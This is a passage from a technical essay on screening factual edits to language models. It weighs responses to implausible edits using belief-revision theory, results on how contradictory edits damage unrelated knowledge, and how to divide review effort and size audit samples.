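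The regression from He and colleagues can supplement these counts, but the tester can't use it on the 200 known errors. The corrections to those errors are all true, so even a perfect Bayesian's belief in them would tend to rise. The regression needs a mixed sample of claims, chosen without regard to whether they are true. Random error in measuring the starting beliefs lowers M, which can hide a real pull towards the prior, so the tester should average each starting belief over several wordings.

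A short reversal test checks whether the screen accepts corrections to falsehoods that have already passed. The tester makes twenty harmless false edits to a copy of the model that won't be deployed, then submits the corrections and counts how many pass. The tester also runs the same corrections through the original model to see how many would have passed before the edits. If 18 of the 20 pass with the original model but only 5 pass with the edited copy, a person will usually have to remove a false edit that gets through this screen.

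## Handling the edits that a screen flags

The operator has to decide what to do with edits that fall below the screen's threshold, and rejection is one option among several. For example, a model trained 18 months ago may still name the finance minister of that time when this edit arrives: "The finance minister resigned in March, and a retired footballer replaced her." By the earlier estimate, the chance that the office has changed hands is about 31%. If the footballer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the successor, the whole claim is about 0.03% likely, and a screen with a 5% threshold flags it.

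| Response | Error it reduces | Error it raises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | False acceptance | False rejection, and entrenchment if the edit corrects an error | Nothing more |
| Hold and look for independent evidence | Both, if the search is good | Neither directly, but true edits arrive late | A search tool or reviewers, and a deadline |
| Suspend the old belief | Confident repetition of an outdated answer | Loss of a correct answer when the report is false | A way to make the model express doubt |
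| Accept part | False rejection of the credible part | False acceptance of that part, if the source invented the whole story | A way to split claims |
| Let evidence accumulate | False rejection of claims with several independent sources | False acceptance of claims that one group keeps repeating | A log of every report and where it came from |
| Accept with a record | False rejection | False acceptance, until someone reverses the edit | A saved copy of the model and a date for checking |

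### Holding an edit while someone looks

Holding an edit works well when a search can settle the matter, as it did for ChatGPT in the Maduro case. It is harder to know what to conclude when the search finds nothing. Suppose a search would confirm a real change of minister 90% of the time and wrongly seem to confirm a false one 2% of the time. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim. For a fact about a small community, the search might confirm a true claim only 30% of the time. The ratio is then 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7, so finding nothing tells the operator almost nothing. A rule that rejects every edit the search can't confirm would treat both cases the same way.

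Booth and Varzinczak, who used the example of the lunch with King Charles, distinguish claims that an explanation could make acceptable from "irreconcilable" claims, which no further information could make acceptable. The footballer's appointment is the first kind, since news that his party had won an election would make it much easier to believe. Such a claim is worth holding, and the operator should search for the missing explanation as well as for the claim itself. An irreconcilable claim would be held forever, so every held edit needs a deadline and a decision about what happens to the edit after the deadline.

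### Suspending the old belief

The two-level rule in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* has one set of highly credible sentences and another of middling ones:

K ⊙ a = K ∗ a, if a is highly credible

K ⊙ a = (K ∗ a) ∩ K, if a is of middling credibility

K ⊙ a = K, otherwise

The middle line keeps only what the agent believes both before and after a full revision. In the example, the agent first believes that the old minister is in office, and after a full revision it would believe that the footballer is. It gives up both beliefs but keeps "the old minister or the footballer is in office", which follows from each. It therefore still rules out the deputy, who may be a much more likely successor than the footballer.

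If the report turns out to be false, the agent can combine the correction with that leftover "or" and conclude that the old minister is in office after all. This property, called N-recovery in the theory, guarantees that the agent gets back everything it gave up.

A language model has no such guarantee. An operator would have to make the model express doubt, but finetuning it on documents that describe an unconfirmed report might make it believe the report. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings in the training documents did little to stop a model from adopting plausible claims. A line in the prompt is safer, for example "The finance minister may have changed since your training; check before answering." The line doesn't mention the footballer, so it leaves open who any successor might be, and the operator can delete it. If the report was false, users will have seen some unnecessary caution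 in the meantime.

### Letting reports add up

*Improvement Operators*, by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, proposed a rule under which each report of a claim always makes the claim more plausible to the agent, but may not change what the agent believes. With enough repetitions, the agent comes to believe the claim. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, study a simple numerical version. Each possible state of the world has a score for how hard it is to believe, and the agent believes whatever has the lowest score. A report adds a fixed amount to the score of every state in which the report is false.

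Suppose the old minister's staying on starts at 0, the deputy's succession at 1 and the footballer's at 3, and each report adds 1.

| Reports received | Old minister | Deputy | Footballer | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | The old minister is in office |
| One for the footballer | 1 | 2 | 3 | The old minister is in office |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 3 | The old minister is in office |
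| Three | 3 | 4 | 3 | One of the two, undecided |
| Four | 4 | 5 | 3 | The footballer is in office |
| Four, then one for the old minister | 4 | 6 | 4 | One of the two, undecided |

After three reports, the agent reaches the state of doubt that the two-level rule produced after one. The last row shows the advantage over ordinary revision, which must always accept the newest report and so would return to the old minister. Schwind and colleagues' main objection to the success postulate is that one wrong report after hundreds of correct ones would leave the agent with a false belief.

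They prove that a class of these operators converges on the truth when the stream has enough correct reports, and their experiments suggest that this usually takes a fairly short sequence. The reports may include errors, as long as the true state is more likely to fit each report than any other single state is. A coordinated campaign for the footballer would break that condition, and the agent would converge on the campaign's story.

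If we read the scores as logarithms of improbability, adding a fixed amount is the same as applying Bayes' rule with the same likelihood ratio for every report. An operator who knows more about the sources can do better by varying the amount, so that a government gazette adds more than an anonymous post and a copied story adds nothing.

Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, combine this idea with a credible set. Their example is an amateur painter who thinks a new picture is poor. Praise from several people doesn't change the painter's opinion at first. Eventually the painter accepts that the picture might be good, and then one more compliment is enough to change the painter's mind. A report outside the credible set leaves beliefs unchanged but moves the claim up the ranking, and the incredible claims closest to the set enter it first. A plausibility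 screen could do the same by lowering the threshold for a flagged claim with each independent report of it. Under this rule, any consistent claim eventually enters the credible set if reports of it continue, and Booth and colleagues assume that the sources are independent.

### Accepting part of a claim

The claim about the minister has two parts, and only the part about the footballer is hard to believe. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) gives a formal account of accepting one part of a claim without the other. In its example, someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it. The robot can do both if the cup is intact, but can only move it if the cup is broken. Earlier rules would have the agent conclude that the broken cup is full or that it never moved, or drop the possibility that it was broken. Under the new rule, the agent replaces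 the report with a weaker one before updating, and may choose a different replacement for each possible initial state of the world.

One version of the rule requires the replacement to be the most informative credible consequence of the original report. That aim is sensible, but a screen with a probability threshold can't follow it mechanically. "The minister resigned" follows from the edit and passes at 31%. "The minister resigned, and either the footballer or her deputy replaced her" also follows, is more informative, and will pass if the deputy was a likely successor, but the source never mentioned the deputy. The operator should therefore split an edit only into claims that the source made, and score each separately.

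Splitting an edit also carries a risk that the formal rule leaves out. If the footballer story is a joke from a satirical website, the resignation is probably invented too, even though it would easily pass the screen on its own. The implausible part is still evidence about the source after the operator sets it aside. If the source is careful, the best response to this edit is to accept the resignation and hold the rest, because the model then stops naming the wrong minister while someone checks the successor.

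### Accepting with a way back

An operator can also accept a flagged edit provisionally. The record should contain the claim, its source, the evidence that would count against it, the model's earlier answer and a review date. A reversal has to bypass the screen, because the edited model may rate the correction as implausible.

Deleting a line from a prompt completely reverses a prompt edit. For an edit to the weights, restoring a saved copy of the model is safer than writing the old answer back in. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, cite earlier work in which edits irreversibly damaged a model's knowledge. Restoring a copy also removes every later edit, so the operator has to keep a record of those edits and reapply them in order. This is manageable for a weekly batch but awkward for a continuous stream. Accepting a flagged edit on trial is unsuitable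 where a wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, could do harm before the edit is reviewed again.

### Do contradictory edits damage other knowledge?

The main result of Clemente and colleagues is a different argument for rejecting edits, which applies even if they are true. They trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones that didn't conflict with them. It still got about 93% of the original facts right. They then trained it on 1,000 facts that contradicted the second set. Accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to 18%, even though those original facts were unrelated to the contradictions.

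The table shows the results for smaller batches and other methods. The first figure in each cell is the share of unrelated old facts the model still got right, and the second is the share of contradicting facts it learned.

| Method | 10 contradicting edits | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning all weights | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| Finetuning the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new facts | 60% / 99% | 54% / 97% | 20% / 100% |
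| ROME | 89% / 24% | 43% / 30% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

The larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also forgot far more after contradicting edits than after compatible ones. Longer training could explain part of the damage from full finetuning, because the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradicting facts. But when the researchers used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models learned fewer of the contradicting facts and still forgot the old facts.

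These results are serious for anyone who edits small models this way, but the damage depends heavily on the method. With ten edits, restricting training to 8,000 neurons preserved 60% of the old facts instead of 11%, and the model learned almost as many new ones. Under full finetuning, ten edits did more damage than a thousand, which suggests that repeatedly training a model on a few sentences is harmful in itself. The researchers tried batches of 10 and 100 only with contradicting facts, so they could not compare these with compatible facts in batches of ten. They also trained on the new facts alone, without mixing in old facts or ordinary text. MEMIT's zeros suggest that it barely worked on this model, and an edit that fails to take hold does little damage. All the models are old and small, and the "old knowledge" was itself a set of recently trained facts, which may be easier to lose than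 facts learned in pretraining.

Even if the damage is as large in current models, it's a poor argument for rejecting implausible edits. A correction contradicts the error it corrects, so a rule against contradictions would keep every error the model has. The damage is better treated as a fixed cost. If accepting a contradicting edit does harm d to other knowledge, where losing a truth counts as 1 and admitting a falsehood as k, the operator should accept it when its probability p of being true, given all the evidence, satisfies

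p > (k + d) / (1 + k)

With k = 1 and d = 0.2, the required probability rises from 50% to 60%. Only a d of 1 or more would justify rejecting every contradicting edit.

A plausibility threshold would also flag the wrong edits for this purpose. "Candidate 17 won the election" is improbable, but it contradicts nothing the model has learned. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a fact was familiar, new or in conflict with what GPT-2 had learned. For the pretrained model, a classifier that used the model's full output probabilities was right 98% of the time, compared with 85% for one that used only the probabilities of the correct answer's words. The new facts were about invented people and places, which probably made them easy to spot, but an operator who worries about damage should still test for contradiction directly.

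Instead of leaving errors in place, Clemente and colleagues suggest that a model keep both the old and the new fact with their dates, as people did when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet. An operator could try this by rewriting "The task force recommends mammograms from 40" as "The task force recommended mammograms from 50 until 2024, when it lowered the age to 40". The new sentence agrees with the older training text. Nobody seems to have tested whether this avoids the damage, but a simple test would be to apply each wording to a separate copy of the model and count how many unrelated facts each copy loses.

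### Dividing the review budget

All the responses so far apply only to flagged edits. In the mostly true stream from the section on thresholds, the screen flagged 280 of 1,000 edits, and 200 of those were true. If reviewers checked all 280 without a mistake, they would recover those 200 truths. But the other 720 edits include 120 plausible falsehoods, 60% of all the falsehoods in the stream, and these would still reach the model. Reviewers therefore have to spend some of their time on edits that the screen accepted.

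The value of a review is the chance that the screen's decision was wrong multiplied by the harm of leaving it uncorrected. The table applies this to the same stream, with invented figures for harm. High-stakes edits concern matters such as drug doses, legal deadlines and accusations against living people. For simplicity, the screen is wrong equally often about high-stakes and low-stakes edits.

| Edits | Number | Chance the decision was wrong | Harm if wrong | Value of one review |
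|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, high stakes | 60 | 17% | 30 | 5.0 |
| Refused, high stakes | 80 | 71% | 5 | 3.6 |
| Refused, low stakes | 200 | 71% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Accepted, low stakes | 660 | 17% | 2 | 0.3 |

If there is time for 100 reviews, choosing them at random from the flagged edits prevents about 153 units of harm, while reviewing the high-stakes flagged edits first prevents 300. The best plan is to review all 60 high-stakes edits that the screen accepted and then 40 of the high-stakes edits that it flagged, which prevents about 443.

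Surprise still matters, because a refused edit is far more likely to be wrong here than an accepted one. Surprise can also help order the edits within a row, if checked samples show that errors are more common at some levels of plausibility than at others. But the operator has to judge the stakes separately, based on the subject of the edit and who would act on it. A short list of subjects that always need review is easier to apply consistently than a harm score for every edit.

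### Auditing a random sample of both piles

The operator should set aside part of the budget to review two random samples, one of rejected edits and one of accepted edits, to estimate the values in the "chance the decision was wrong" column. Edits chosen for review because of their stakes can't be used for this estimate because they aren't typical.

To estimate a share p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the sample needs about

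n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

edits. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so without any idea of the answer the operator should assume 0.5. For a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384.2, which rounds up to 385 rejected edits. A share near 20% needs only about 250, as in the test on news. A margin of ten points takes only 97, which makes a reasonable first audit for each of several subjects or groups before anyone considers group-specific thresholds.

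A small pile needs a smaller sample, because each review covers more of it. If the screen has rejected N edits in total, the worst-case figure becomes

n = 384.2 / (1 + 383.2/N)

For the 280 rejected edits in the example, that is 163.

The sample of rejected edits gives the share of refusals that were mistakes, 71% in this stream. The false rejection rate is a different number, and it takes both samples to calculate:

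false rejection rate = true rejected edits / (true rejected edits + true accepted edits)

About 200 of the 280 rejected edits (71%) and 600 of the 720 accepted edits (83%) are true, so the screen rejects about 25% of true edits. If each share could be off by five points, this rate lies between about 23% and 28%. The same two samples also give the false acceptance rate, and with it the break-even ratio.

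Reviewers should get the two samples mixed, without the screen's verdicts or scores. The operator should sample from distinct claims rather than from individual submissions, because otherwise a correction submitted fifty times will dominate the sample.

Reviewers won't be able to settle some claims, and leaving these out would bias the result, since facts about small communities are among the hardest to confirm. If reviewers find that 231 of 385 rejected edits were true and 96 false, and can't settle the other 58, the share of true edits in the sample is anywhere from 60% to 75%. That range is wider than the sampling error, so a few days spent on the 58 unsettled claims would improve the estimate more than another hundred reviews. The operator should also recheck part of each audit a year later, because researchers will have settled some of the scientific claims by then.
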